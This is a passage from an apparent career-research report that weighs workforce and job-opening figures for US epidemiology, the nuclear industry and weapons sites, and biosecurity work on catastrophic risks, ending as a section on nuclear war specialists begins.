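The survey covers only the prevention and control of infectious diseases. A gap found this way would be more relevant to pandemic work than the 80,000 in Staffing Up, because it would leave out diabetes, injuries and maternal health. But most of the posts could still be in tuberculosis or hospital infection, so a reader would need a breakdown like the American one before drawing conclusions about worst-case outbreaks.

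The survey's purpose was also similar to CSTE's. Governments wanted to know where to invest, so any gap the survey identified would be a need gap too. The American hiring figures are a poor guide for European applicants because they depend heavily on US federal decisions.

### Funding and jobs since 2024

CSTE's report has a later date, but departments answered its survey between January and April 2024, when many still had pandemic money to spend. On average, federal funds paid for 84% of a state's epidemiology staff. A single Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) programme that supports state epidemiology and laboratories funded more than a quarter of all state epidemiologists. Respiratory disease and preparedness were among the areas with the highest share of federal funding, so some of the jobs most relevant to pandemics were also among the most vulnerable to federal funding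 cuts.

Departments expected to lose about 1,020 epidemiologists, nearly a fifth of the workforce, when the pandemic money ran out. That is 335 more than the posts they were working to fill. The comparison is rough, because the vacancies were counted on a particular date, the losses would come later, and departments could move some temporary staff into permanent jobs. Even so, departments that wanted 2,537 more epidemiologists expected to end up with fewer than they had. The Big Cities Health Coalition (2024) reported that its members expected to lose 440 epidemiologists, or 24% of their workforce.

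In March 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would cut about 10,000 employees, including roughly 2,400 at the CDC. It also moved to cancel about $11 billion in pandemic-era grants, much of it held by state and local health departments. A group of states sued, and a federal judge blocked the cancellations for those states. The department also called back some of the dismissed CDC staff.

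These announcements can't be used to calculate how many state and local posts were lost, because some grants had little time left to run, some departments found other money, and the court order protected only the states that had sued. The expected losses of 1,020 and 440 are forecasts from before the cuts, so it would be a mistake to quote them as a record of what happened. CSTE recommended further surveys to measure the effect of the end of pandemic funding. Until there is a new count, the 685 posts that states were working to fill in early 2024 are a poor guide to hiring in 2026, when the number may well be lower.

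The official long-range forecast is much more favorable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), published in August, forecasts 19% growth in epidemiologist jobs from 2025 to 2035, much faster than the average occupation, and about 800 openings a year.

Those openings cover the whole country and every kind of employer, including hospitals and universities. Many will arise when somebody leaves, and some of the people leaving will be senior, so fewer than 800 of the openings must be entry-level, though the projection doesn't show how many. The bureau's growth forecast also rose from only 4.6% before the pandemic to about 31% in February 2021, according to The Epidemiology Monitor's *Bureau Of Labor Statistics Predicts Epidemiology Jobs Will Increase Significantly*. Even an accurate ten-year projection can be little help to someone who graduates in a year with few openings.

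New graduates usually need a master's degree to enter the occupation. CSTE notes that public health programmes have attracted growing numbers of students over the past few decades without a matching rise in the number who go to work for government agencies. Low pay and slow hiring explain some of this. CSTE urges departments to shorten their hiring process and to explain civil service examinations better. Some graduates may want a government job but find no vacancy. As early as 2024, one state epidemiologist wrote that budget uncertainty had left the department "unable to recruit or hire new staff".

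Graduates in 2025 and 2026 have probably also competed with experienced people who lost federal or grant-funded jobs. A laid-off epidemiologist who has spent five years investigating outbreaks is a strong candidate for a job that a health department might otherwise have given to a beginner. This competition will vary by state and specialty, and the job market in informatics may have stayed stronger than most.

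Applicants to a health department can get more recent information than any of these surveys contain by asking which grant pays for the job and when it ends. A job with a permanent title is still not very secure if the salary depends on a federal grant that ends in eight months.

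## Checking the nuclear workforce figures

The largest figure cited for the American nuclear workforce is 375,000. It comes from *Pathways to Commercial Liftoff: Advanced Nuclear*, a Department of Energy report from March 2023 that Kozeracki, Scott and colleagues (2024) later updated. Marler and Heler (2023), in *Factors Affecting Hiring and Retaining the Nuclear Workforce*, describe it as the number of jobs needed to manufacture, construct and operate 200 gigawatts (GW) of new reactors by 2050. The existing American fleet has a capacity of about 97 GW, so the new reactors would add about twice that.

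The figure is believable as a staffing estimate for that programme. Marler and Heler also cite a projection by the Nuclear Energy Agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of 1,800 jobs for each 1 GW reactor. At that rate, 200 GW would need 360,000 people.

But most of these jobs are unfunded, because nobody has ordered most of the reactors. In 2023, according to Marler and Heler, utilities were waiting for developers to announce designs and prices, developers were waiting for suppliers, and up to $300 billion in financing was unused. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, would have had to increase the applications it handled from about 0.5 GW a year to 13 GW.

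The politics have since become more favourable. In 2025 President Trump set a target of 400 GW by 2050, about four times the present capacity, but this does not guarantee that anyone will order reactors. The department had projected that advanced reactors would need 236,000 workers by 2035, whereas *The Nuclear Workforce* (Vinoski and Hiatt, 2026), a brief from the National Center for Energy Analytics, forecasts direct employment of about 60,800 in the whole American nuclear power industry that year. The department included factory work that the brief may leave out, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

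Most of the 375,000 workers would not be nuclear engineers. Vinoski and Hiatt estimate that during construction, electricians, welders, pipefitters and other skilled tradespeople make up 50% to 60% of the staff, and engineers of all kinds make up 12% to 18%. They think the number of nuclear engineers would have to roughly double in a 200 GW expansion. They put the national total at about 15,400, so even if all of that had to double, the increase would be about 4% of 375,000.

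People tend to drop this detail when they repeat the figure. Mobley (2023), in the *NN Asks* column of the magazine *Nuclear News*, discussed what universities should do about the need for 375,000 "additional individuals". Universities would have to train some of them, but a student who reads such a column could easily conclude that there will be 375,000 jobs for graduates.

The Department of Energy has also changed its numbers. Its *Advanced Nuclear* (2025) puts the number of trained nuclear workers at about 100,000 and sets a target of 300,000 to 400,000 for 2050. This range appears to be a total, like the 300 GW capacity target in the same list. If so, the country would need 200,000 to 300,000 more workers, which is fewer than the older estimate of 375,000 that some people may still quote.

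### Why the published totals differ

The Department of Energy also counts people who already work in nuclear energy. According to its *3 Workforce Trends in Nuclear Energy in 2025* (2025), the department's annual employment survey found 67,900 of them in 2024, almost the same as the year before. About 85% worked in power generation and the rest in nuclear fuel. The survey covers builders, manufacturers, wholesalers and professional firms as well as the utilities that run the plants.

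| Figure | Publisher | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 375,000 | Department of Energy, 2023 | Jobs in making, building and running 200 GW of new reactors by 2050 |
| 300,000–400,000 | Department of Energy, January 2025 | Target for trained nuclear workers in 2050, up from about 100,000 |
| 67,900 | Department of Energy, December 2025 | People working in nuclear power generation and fuel in 2024 |
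| 52,900, rising to just over 66,000, then 60,800 | National Center for Energy Analytics (Vinoski and Hiatt), May 2026 | Direct employment in 2025, at the 2031 peak and in 2035 |

The National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank, commissioned its projection from the University of Southern California's business school. The researchers used estimates by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, and the financial reports and news releases of reactor operators. They left out the fuel industry, which accounts for roughly 10,000 of the difference between their figure of 52,900 and the department's 67,900. The other 5,000 or so probably comes from using company data instead of a survey.

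How much the industry seems to be growing depends on the starting point. A peak of 66,000 is a 25% increase from 52,900, but only a 14% increase from 57,900, the department's count of people in power generation, which Vinoski and Hiatt also use as a baseline.

They offer two other scenarios. If only two closed plants restart and new construction is late, employment peaks at 57,000 to 60,000. If every planned restart goes ahead and companies build new reactors quickly, employment could reach 80,000 to 85,000 by 2030 or 2031. Even that would add at most about 32,000 jobs to the 2025 total, less than a tenth of 375,000.

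Many of the new jobs would also be temporary. Vinoski and Hiatt expect the number of skilled tradespeople to roughly double by 2030, from 8,200–9,100 to 16,000–21,500. In the middle scenario, total employment then falls by about 5,000 between 2031 and 2035 as construction finishes. Welders can move on to shipyards or chip factories, so this matters less for them than for workers with narrower skills.

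For someone looking for work now, the more useful figure is the number of workers existing plants have to replace, which Marler and Heler put at about 4,000 a year. Staff turnover averaged 7.3% from 2010 to 2022, and 7.3% of 52,900 is about 3,900, close to their estimate. These openings don't depend on new reactors. Many of them suit beginners, because plants train their own staff. A new reactor operator, for example, trains for 18 to 24 months to get a licence.

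In the department's survey, over 80% of employers in nuclear construction, manufacturing, wholesale trade, professional services and utilities reported at least some difficulty hiring in 2024, and 63% of manufacturers called it "very difficult". These answers are better evidence of a present shortage than a projection for 2050 is, although they don't show how many posts were open or how much pay employers offered. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, cites a human resources specialist who thinks talent is plentiful and blames slow, confusing recruitment for keeping skilled people out.

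### Nuclear engineers and their degrees

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects almost no growth in employment of nuclear engineers. *Nuclear Engineers*, last revised in August 2026, gives employment of 16,600 in both 2025 and 2035, compared with expected growth of 8% for engineering as a whole. The bureau still expects about 800 openings a year for nuclear engineers, mostly to replace people who retire or move to another occupation. For nuclear technicians, it projected an 8% fall in employment between 2024 and 2034, with about 700 openings a year, all to replace workers who leave.

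The bureau attributes its flat forecast to limited construction of new plants and greater attention to renewable energy. This reasoning fits poorly with current plans for restarts and new reactors, so the forecast may well be too low. Vinoski and Hiatt expect engineering jobs in nuclear power to rise from about 7,000 in 2025 to between 9,200 and 10,400 by 2030, although their figures include mechanical, electrical and civil engineers.

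Only 21% of nuclear engineers, about 3,500 people, work in nuclear power generation, so a boom in nuclear power would have a limited effect on their job market. If power plants needed 50% more nuclear engineers, the occupation would grow by roughly 10%. The other large employers are research organisations, engineering firms and the federal government, including the military.

Meanwhile, the number of bachelor's degrees in nuclear engineering awarded by American universities fell by 25% between 2012 and 2022, to 454, according to the *Nuclear Engineering Enrollments and Degrees Survey*. The Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education (ORISE) runs the survey for the Department of Energy. In January 2026, the 2022 figures were still ORISE's latest, so they don't show how many students are graduating now.

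The fall looks so steep partly because the 2012 figure was high. ORISE counted 610 bachelor's degrees in 2012 but only 443 in 2010, slightly fewer than in 2022. The enrolment figures are more worrying. About 1,470 students were in the last two years of a nuclear engineering degree in 2022, 24% fewer than in 2016, although only 25 of the 35 programmes supplied enrolment data. ORAU, the university association that runs ORISE, reports in *The Role of Universities* that master's degrees rose by 20% between 2021 and 2022, but it still concludes that enrolment is not keeping up with predicted demand.

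Subtracting 454 graduates from 800 openings gives an apparent shortfall of 346 a year. Folk distrusted this kind of sum in the 1960s, and it has the same faults here. It leaves out people with master's degrees and doctorates, as well as people who enter from other subjects. The bureau says that employers commonly accept a degree in another branch of engineering or in a physical science. Some of the 454 will also choose a different career, and some of the 800 openings will be too senior for them. Depending on the size of these adjustments, graduates could be scarce or sufficient.

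Pay doesn't settle the question either. The median nuclear engineer earned $133,970 in May 2025, 23% more than the median for all engineers. But a high salary can simply reflect difficult or specialised work, and the pay test is about growth. The median for nuclear engineers was about 5% above the $127,520 in the Department of Energy's 2025 report, but a single rise with nothing to compare it against is weak evidence.

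Retention figures give more support to the claim of a shortage. Marler and Heler found that annual turnover among engineers at nuclear plants nearly doubled, from 6.9% in 2020 to 12.8% in 2022. They attribute this to demand for engineers in other industries. Job changes were unusually common in many occupations during the pandemic, so the rate may have fallen since.

The evidence suggests that new nuclear engineers have decent prospects, mainly because older ones leave. Entry doesn't require previous experience, and employers who lose an eighth of their engineers in a year have a strong reason to hire. The evidence does not support the claim of a national shortage on the scale of 375,000.

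### Staff who maintain warheads

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the Department of Energy, maintains America's nuclear warheads. It has about 2,000 federal employees, who oversee more than 60,000 contractor staff at laboratories, production plants and other sites. The Stimson Center takes this count from the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025). NNSA (2024) gives a total of more than 65,000. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted about 1,800 federal staff and more than 55,000 contractor staff in 2024. The totals may differ because each body decides which contractors to include.

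Few of these people handle warheads. The headline totals include researchers, production workers, project managers and administrators. They also include staff who work on arms control, nonproliferation and nuclear emergencies, which are part of NNSA's mission, but don't list these staff separately.

This work is funded, unlike the programme for 200 GW of reactors. NNSA's appropriation rose from $14.7 billion to $24.1 billion over seven budgets. The Stimson Center reports that 18% of the workforce could already retire and that more than half has been at its current site for less than five years. The second figure suggests a lot of recent hiring, but it doesn't show how many of the new hires were beginners, because some will have come from similar jobs elsewhere.

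More than 750 people have been through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA)'s graduate fellowship, and about 85% of them went on to positions connected with national security. An NNSA-sponsored consortium of universities and laboratories has supported 637 students, of whom 306 took nuclear security jobs in government, industry or academia. Applicants often need a security clearance, which can take a long time to obtain.

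Claims that NNSA is understaffed usually refer to its federal employees. In a 2020 study, the agency concluded that it would need 2,369 of them by 2026, but the budget request for that year was for 2,003, which is 366 fewer. In 2024, FedManager's *NNSA Must Budget for More Staff* described planned requests as about 200 posts below the level in the study, so the gap between the request and the study has grown.

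In February 2025 the government fired about 350 NNSA employees and then took them back. The Stimson Center found no lasting effect, but Press Enterprise's *Understaffed nuke agency hit by DOGE and safety worries* reports that experts thought the job cuts had made specialists wary of joining. Salem (2026), in *NNSA Williams*, reports that the agency's administrator told lawmakers in April that he planned to hire about 100 federal employees to rebuild after staff losses. For an applicant, those 100 planned hires are a better guide to federal openings than the 366 unfunded posts, although contractors have far more jobs than the agency.

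Some posts also need experience that a newcomer can't have. In May 2022, fully qualified employees held fewer than a third of the posts for facility representatives, who oversee safety, at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee and the Pantex plant in Texas. A site could fill such a post with a graduate, but it would still have to wait for that person to qualify.

The vacancy rate at the Department of Energy's cleanup office, which deals with contamination from decades of weapons production, is misleading. The American Nuclear Society's *GAO: Staffing problems continue to plague DOE-EM* (2026) reports that 45% of the office's federal posts were vacant at the end of the 2025 fiscal year. Auditors calculated that rate against the 1,515 staff the office had judged necessary in 2023, a gap of about 680 people. The office now proposes a workforce of only 950, roughly 120 more than the 830 or so employees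 it had. It has permission to hire 174 people to cover current and future gaps.

In one year 409 people left the office, 312 of them through the government's deferred resignation programme, which paid federal employees to leave. GAO also reports a vacancy rate of 55% in nuclear engineering, again measured against the 2023 estimate of need. This represents only 23 posts, so it is not a large opportunity for graduates.

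### Guards at weapons sites and power plants

The Stimson Center counts everyone in NNSA's laboratories and plants as part of the "nuclear security workforce". The people who physically guard nuclear weapons and power stations are a much smaller group. About 6,000 of the Air Force's 27,000 active-duty security personnel have nuclear assignments, as do about 1,000 of the 10,000 people in the Navy's equivalent career field. Vinoski and Hiatt estimate that power plants had another 4,800 to 5,500 security staff in 2025. The total is roughly 12,000, not counting the guards at NNSA's sites.

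The military has filled most of its nuclear guard posts. The Navy had filled 95% of its posts in January 2026, up from 92% a year earlier, and Air Force officials estimated a similar level. But to do this, the Air Force gives nuclear posts priority and leaves other security posts empty. It also usually misses its annual recruitment target for security forces, and it lacks mid-level officers with nuclear experience. New weapons at more bases could require up to 1,000 additional guards.

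These jobs are open to beginners. Both services accept recruits with a high school diploma, and junior Air Force staff learn on the job beside sergeants who are also new to nuclear work. More recruits would help the Air Force meet its target but wouldn't give it the experienced officers it lacks. The Air Force says the 2025 cuts made this worse because experienced civilian specialists left and military staff had to take on more of the work.

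Marler and Heler found that turnover among guards at nuclear plants rose from 8.0% in 2020 to 15.6% in 2022, the highest rate of any job group in the plants. If that rate still held, plants would need to replace about 800 guards a year, which matches the number of nuclear engineers the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employers to need each year. Participants in a Stimson Center discussion said that more applicants were failing background checks because of drug use, and that better military pay had reduced the supply of former soldiers.

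Vinoski and Hiatt expect the number of plant guards to reach 5,600 to 6,500 by 2030. After that, the number depends on small reactors, whose developers hope to save money by having fewer guards at each site. Security specialists doubt that the regulator will allow as large a reduction as the developers want. If companies build many small plants, the total number of guards could rise even with fewer at each one.

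### Safeguards inspectors

Safeguards inspectors check that governments are not diverting nuclear material from civilian uses into weapons. They visit reactors and fuel plants, compare the material there with official records, and examine seals and camera footage. The IAEA employs only a few hundred inspectors, which is probably fewer than the number of guards American nuclear power plants lose in a year of high turnover.

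The American totals do not include these inspectors, because the IAEA is an international organisation that recruits from its member states. It generally looks for people with several years of relevant experience, so inspection is unlikely to be someone's first job. The American layoffs of 2025 did not directly remove any inspectors, but the United States is the agency's largest funder, and a cut in its contribution could reduce hiring.

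Some Americans support safeguards from within the United States, for example by developing measuring equipment at a national laboratory. They are counted in the same workforce of about 62,000 as the people who build and maintain warheads, so hiring in that workforce could rise by thousands without adding any safeguards jobs.

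## Counting people and jobs focused on worst-case biological events

Official statistics don't seem to count the people who work on worst-case biological events, because payrolls don't record why somebody does a job. Anyone who wants a number has to start by deciding which jobs to include.

### Which jobs are catastrophe-focused

One way to decide whether a job is catastrophe-focused is to ask what would happen to it if we knew that no outbreak would ever be worse than COVID-19. Governments would still pay for vaccines and disease surveillance, because COVID-19 was bad enough to justify them. Jobs that would disappear or have to be redesigned are catastrophe-focused, and the rest belong to the broad field.

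A job preparing for bioterrorism doesn't automatically count as focused on worst-case biological events. In 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and news offices, and five people died. Police forces and laboratories would prepare for another attack like that even if no attack could ever threaten civilisation.

*GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026), a newsletter of updates from biosecurity organisations, listed about fifteen kinds of open jobs. One was operations coordinator at the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. Mirror life means organisms built from mirror-image molecules. DNA and most amino acids can exist in two forms, like left and right hands, and natural life almost always uses the same one. Some scientists fear that bacteria built from the opposite forms would escape immune defences and natural predators and spread through soil, water and air. Nobody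 has made such an organism, so there are no ordinary mirror outbreaks to manage. Under the guarantee, the fund would have no purpose and the job would no longer exist. The job therefore passes, even if the work is mostly administrative, such as handling contracts and booking travel.

SecureBio's advert for an *NAO Head of Biosecurity Response*, which closed in October 2025, offered $130,000 to $170,000. The post was at the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a SecureBio project building an early warning system for catastrophic pandemics, including engineered ones. Under the guarantee, cities would still sequence wastewater to track influenza and new variants of COVID-19, but they would have much less reason to search for engineered pathogens that nobody has seen before. The job might survive in a different form, so it passes as well.

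The Foundation for American Innovation wanted a research fellow in clinical trial policy, but that post fails the test for a job focused on worst-case biological events. Faster trials would help in a severe pandemic, but they would also bring cancer drugs to patients sooner, and people would want the same reforms if pandemics didn't exist. A job on the foundation's campaign for mandatory screening of DNA orders would have a stronger claim to be counted, so it is safer to apply the test to each post than to a whole organisation.

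Google DeepMind was hiring a lead threat modeller for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, someone who works out how an attacker might use an AI model to do harm. Part of the job would still exist under the guarantee, because an AI company would want to stop people from using its products to make nerve gas whatever it thought about pandemics. Counting it as half a job is probably fairer than counting it as one or none. The same person could also be included in a count of AI safety workers.

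The hardest job on the list to classify is science lead at Intercept, a new $500 million fund that aims to end respiratory infections. Colds and influenza cause enough misery to justify the fund, so the job would exist even if worst-case events were guaranteed not to happen. Whether the science lead would do it in the same way depends on what the fund buys. A vaccine against common cold viruses works only against those viruses, whereas cleaning indoor air could also stop an engineered airborne pathogen. If the fund accepted fewer prevented colds per dollar to get that wider protection, concern about the worst case would be shaping the job. Without evidence of such a choice, the job belongs in the broad field, although it may be one of the more useful jobs there. An applicant could ask at interview what the fund would stop doing if severe pandemics were impossible.

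The test will miss some people who focus on worst-case events and count others who don't. A charity whose donors worry about extinction has a reason to use the word "catastrophic" in its adverts, while a defence laboratory may have a reason to say very little. The test also measures a job's purpose rather than its value, so a job that fails the test may still do a lot of good in a catastrophe.

### How many people do this work

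The best-known count is by Chris Bakerlee, who works on biosecurity at Coefficient Giving. He found that about 160 people in the world work full-time on reducing existential risk from biology, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. State health departments alone were trying to fill 685 epidemiology posts in early 2024, more than four times as many.

Coefficient Giving funds much of this field, so Bakerlee is better placed than almost anyone to count the people working in it. But he gives the total without a breakdown, in a post that asks more people to join. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, by a member of the groups team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, also gives a figure of about 160, but this is almost certainly the same estimate, so it adds no independent support.

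Existential risk is a stricter standard than the death of 10% of humanity. Someone preparing for a pandemic that kills a billion people, but from which the world recovers, might pass the 10% test and still not be counted in Bakerlee's total. That total also leaves out anyone who works on the problem two days a week.

The number of organisations in the field gives a rough check on Bakerlee's figure of 160 people. Tessa and Anemone (2025) described their newsletter, *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025*, as covering organisations that work to reduce global catastrophic biological risks, and 16 organisations reported news in it. If all 160 people worked at those 16, they would average ten each, which is believable for small nonprofits. However, the 16 included CEPI, a global partnership that develops vaccines against epidemic threats. Most vaccine development would go ahead under the guarantee,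 so adding CEPI's whole staff would inflate the total. Leaving them all out would also be a mistake if some work on diseases that nobody has identified yet.

Staff lists have the same weakness in Europe. *Map of the biosecurity landscape* (Görlitz, Grimm and colleagues, 2023) lists seven European think tanks and research centres with an explicit focus on catastrophic or existential risks. Several also work on AI or other dangers, so only some of their staff work on biosecurity. One of the seven, the Future of Humanity Institute, closed in 2024.

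The map also places most of the relevant technical work in universities and, to a lesser extent, companies, which makes a headcount harder. A professor who develops better air filters may contribute more than some full-time specialists without calling herself one. The map also lists government bodies such as the US National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center, which supports intelligence assessments of biological threats. Some of its staff would probably pass the test, but outsiders can't easily tell how many.

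#### The treaty unit and mirror life

The support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention, or BWC, is often used to show how small the field is. The treaty bans biological weapons and has 189 member states, but unlike the chemical weapons treaty, it has no international organisation to implement it. When Gregory Lewis wrote his 80,000 Hours profile, the unit had about three staff. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) records that member states decided in 2022 to increase the unit from three staff to four, though fewer may be working there at any given time.

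Even these four may not count as focused on worst-case events. They organise meetings, encourage more countries to join, and collect the annual reports in which governments describe their laboratories and outbreaks. Countries would want to ban anthrax weapons and attacks on crops even if no worse attack were possible, and the unit would probably run the meetings in much the same way. The treaty's members have also been discussing how to check that countries comply, and are due to consider the results by 2027, at their next review conference. If they eventually create an inspection body, it would need far more than four people.

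Mirror life is a much clearer case. Bakerlee says that only about ten people work on it full-time. Because the group is so small, he thinks somebody serious could become a strong voice on mirror life policy in their own country within months. But there are very few jobs. In July 2026, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund was advertising only two posts, an operations coordinator and an associate to its executive director. If both were new positions, filling them would increase the world's full-time workforce on mirror life by about a fifth.

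#### A reasonable range

There is no reliable count of everyone who would pass the test. The figures below, in full-time equivalents, start from Bakerlee's count (with a margin of about a quarter either way) and add guesses for the people it probably misses.

| Group | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time specialists in existential biological risk | 130 | 200 |
| Part-time work at think tanks and research centres | 20 | 100 |
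| Government and military staff | 30 | 400 |
| University and company researchers | 20 | 300 |
| Total | 200 | 1,000 |

Much of the range's width comes from uncertainty about the number of government staff. If ten countries each had three such people, the total would be 30, and if twenty countries each had twenty, it would be 400. Public information doesn't rule out either figure. Someone who knew the American and Chinese biodefence programmes well could probably narrow the range a great deal, and might also shift it up or down.

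For career advice, the figure of 160 specialists is more useful than the figure of 1,000, provided the adviser says where it came from and what it leaves out, because those specialists work mostly in organisations that advertise jobs openly. Many of the others counted in the 1,000 hold posts that require a security clearance or a university appointment, and their employers would not describe the jobs as focused on worst-case biological events.

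### What the job board advertised

80,000 Hours also runs a job board. In a forum comment, a member of its staff gave the number of biosecurity posts the board had advertised in 2025, divided by the experience each one asked for:

| Experience level | Posts |
|---|---|
| Entry level | 32 |
| Entry level or junior (1–4 years) | 12 |
| Junior (1–4 years) | 69 |
| Junior or mid-level (5–9 years) | 31 |
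| Mid-level (5–9 years) | 73 |
| Mid-level or senior (10 years or more) | 20 |
| Senior (10 years or more) | 40 |
| Several levels | 10 |
| **Total** | **287** |

Of the 287 posts, 44 (15%) were explicitly open to entry-level applicants. Another 100 were junior posts, so 144, almost exactly half, named a level below five years' experience. The ten posts for several levels could raise either figure slightly.

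Going by the stated requirements, a graduate could apply for 44 of these jobs straight out of university and 144 after a year or two in another relevant job. She would not necessarily be more likely to get one, because applicants with more experience can apply for the same jobs.

These counts come from one board, and the staff member acknowledged that they don't find every opportunity and that their values affect what they post. The comment may also have been written before the end of the year, in which case the full total would be higher. It gives the experience that employers asked for, and the people they hired may have had more.

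If the field has 160 full-time people, as Bakerlee estimates, the 287 posts on the board in a single year can't plausibly all have been openings for specialists. If the field grew by a quarter and also replaced 15% of its staff, it would have 40 new posts and 24 replacements, or 64 openings. The other 223 posts would have to be jobs in the wider biosecurity field, or short projects and fellowships that aren't jobs.

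If entry-level posts were as common among those 64 openings as on the board as a whole, there would be about ten in a year. This is only an illustration, since both growth and turnover are guesses. But the assumptions would have to be very different for all 44 advertised entry-level posts to be first jobs working on worst-case biology.

### The dispute over beginners

The staff member posted the counts in reply to a young entrant, who had argued that biosecurity employers mostly want people with years of experience or an advanced degree. The entrant had come to the field in 2023 and found plenty of courses and short research projects, but finding a full-time job afterwards was much harder. According to the entrant, small organisations are too busy to train anyone, and can move a microbiologist with a doctorate or a former congressional aide into biosecurity work faster than they can teach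 a 22-year-old from scratch.

The entrant cited fellowships' entry criteria as evidence. The Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative (ELBI) calls for a master's degree or doctorate, current doctoral study, or at least three years of relevant professional experience. The Fellowship for Ending Bioweapons Programs calls for a graduate degree or enrolment in a doctorate. The Horizon Fellowship, which places people in American policy jobs, has a junior track at think tanks but strongly prefers more qualified candidates for placements in Congress and the executive branch.

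These examples are weak evidence about who can get an ordinary research assistant's job, because a programme for emerging leaders will want people who have already started a career. The job board is a better sample, and its counts are evidence against the idea that employers in the field only want experienced people. The staff member agreed that there weren't many openings for junior people but doubted that a preference for experience was the cause.

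The entrant had looked at the same kind of listing and found two common types. Some were part-time projects, chances to test one's fit, or forms for registering interest in future work. Others were full-time jobs labeled junior that were also open to senior candidates or required a graduate degree. Based on a personal search, mainly in the United States and other Western countries, the entrant thought at the time of the exchange that it would be hard to find more than five to ten entry-level jobs that a young person without a doctorate could compete for.

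Another commenter suggested checking whether the people hired had only the experience the adverts asked for. This would probably settle more of the argument than counting more adverts, but nobody in the discussion had the data.

In the July 2026 newsletter, three organisations named eight new staff, none with an obviously junior title. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, called its three "senior hires", and the other five included two senior programme associates, a chief of staff and a senior strategy adviser. Organisations may be more likely to announce a new associate director than a new research assistant, so these eight announcements don't show that beginners are never hired. The newsletter's job list also includes several posts for leads and senior staff. The posts that sound most open to beginners are mainly administrative, and even an executive assistant to a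 chief executive often needs experience.

SecureBio, for example, did want applicants for a fairly junior post. One of its project leaders told the entrant that the organisation had hired mostly senior people but was looking for a bioinformatics engineer to work on software for the Nucleic Acid Observatory. The job required no further degree, but it did require at least two years of professional experience, so a new graduate would have had little chance of getting it. SecureBio was offering a significant bonus to anyone who referred a successful candidate, which suggests that suitable people were hard to find.

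The same project leader had earlier been telling interested software engineers, some of whom seemed very good, that SecureBio had no job for them. Hiring depended on funding and on unsettled questions of strategy. SecureBio later had an open post and needed someone capable to fill it. Someone who saw only one of these periods could have confidently generalised from it to the whole field.

The engineering student's LinkedIn search, which showed 300 applicants per listing, deserves less weight than any of this, partly because an online counter may include people who never finished the application. The student also guessed that each role had 50 or more qualified applicants, but in another version of the question the student had heard this ratio from others.

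### How many people apply

Employers in this field seldom publish how many applications they receive. Fellowships sometimes do, and two recent figures are available.

*Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025) reports that more than 270 people applied for 25 places in the 2026 ELBI class, about 11 for each place. Fellows attend three workshops during the year and keep their existing jobs. The new class includes people from the World Health Organization, the European Commission, the UK Cabinet Office, SecureBio and the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. The programme has more than 330 alumni, about twice as many people as Bakerlee counted, so many of them must work in the wider field or have left it.

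The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs received over 2,400 applications from more than 100 countries for its Youth for Biosecurity Fellowship (UNODA, 2025). It chose 20 early-career scientists from the Global South, so there were at least 120 applicants for each place. The fellowship lasts three months and consists of five online workshops and a visit to Geneva.

These ratios differ by a factor of eleven, so a claim that "biosecurity" has so many applicants per place means little unless it names the programme. The field may well have many beginners and far fewer experienced people, but the difference in ratios doesn't establish this. ELBI's entry rules would reduce the number of applicants in any case, while the UN programme draws on a huge population with few alternatives and requires much less commitment than a job does. Neither figure shows how many of the rejected applicants could have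 done the work.

Newer programmes are more open to beginners. Pivotal (2026), an organisation best known for AI safety fellowships, advertised a nine-week biodefence fellowship in London for at least 20 people, with a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000. It invited strong undergraduates to apply and required no experience in biology. It also offered $1,000 to anyone who recommended a successful candidate. The announcement came before applications closed, so it doesn't show how many people wanted the places.

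More such programmes may follow, because funders want them. In *A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding*, Abbey, a member of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, asks other organisations to run workshops, training and mentorship. She says there are a handful of programmes on AI and biology but very little training on physical defences such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air.

*If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* goes further and says a lack of people is the field's main constraint. However, its advice to students is mostly to start a campus group, host events, write for student newspapers and persuade older professionals to change career. This work may be useful, but it is generally unpaid. The post also describes the community as geared towards people who are mid-career or later.

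It also gives a plausible reason for the bottleneck. Its author has helped launch several research programmes and found that mentors' time was the scarcest resource. The announcement of Pivotal's first cohort names 17 mentors for about 20 participants, and those 17 equal more than a tenth of Bakerlee's worldwide total. Four more programmes of that size would need another 68 mentors if none were shared. Employers probably face a similar limit, since someone has to supervise a new graduate and a team of six may have nobody to spare.

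Braithwaite (2026), who co-founded the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub, reports that around half of the fellows in one AI and biosecurity programme were in biosecurity jobs within months of finishing. She doesn't give the size of the group or say how many already had relevant careers. She describes the cohort as very impressive, so some of them might have found jobs without the fellowship.

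## Counting people and jobs focused on nuclear war

There seems to be no published count of nuclear war specialists, even a rough one like Bakerlee's estimate of 160 for existential biological risk. The test used for biosecurity jobs also works here if the guarantee is that no large nuclear war will happen. Many people who pass it work for governments, negotiating limits on weapons and checking that other countries follow them. Others study deterrence and arms control at institutes and universities, or campaign for smaller arsenals. A few estimate what a war would do to the climate and the food supply.

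### Arms control staff in government

The Arms Control Association's *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?* (2025) describes the American government's experts as a "relatively small but key cadre". They are hard to count because they are spread across the State Department, the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies.

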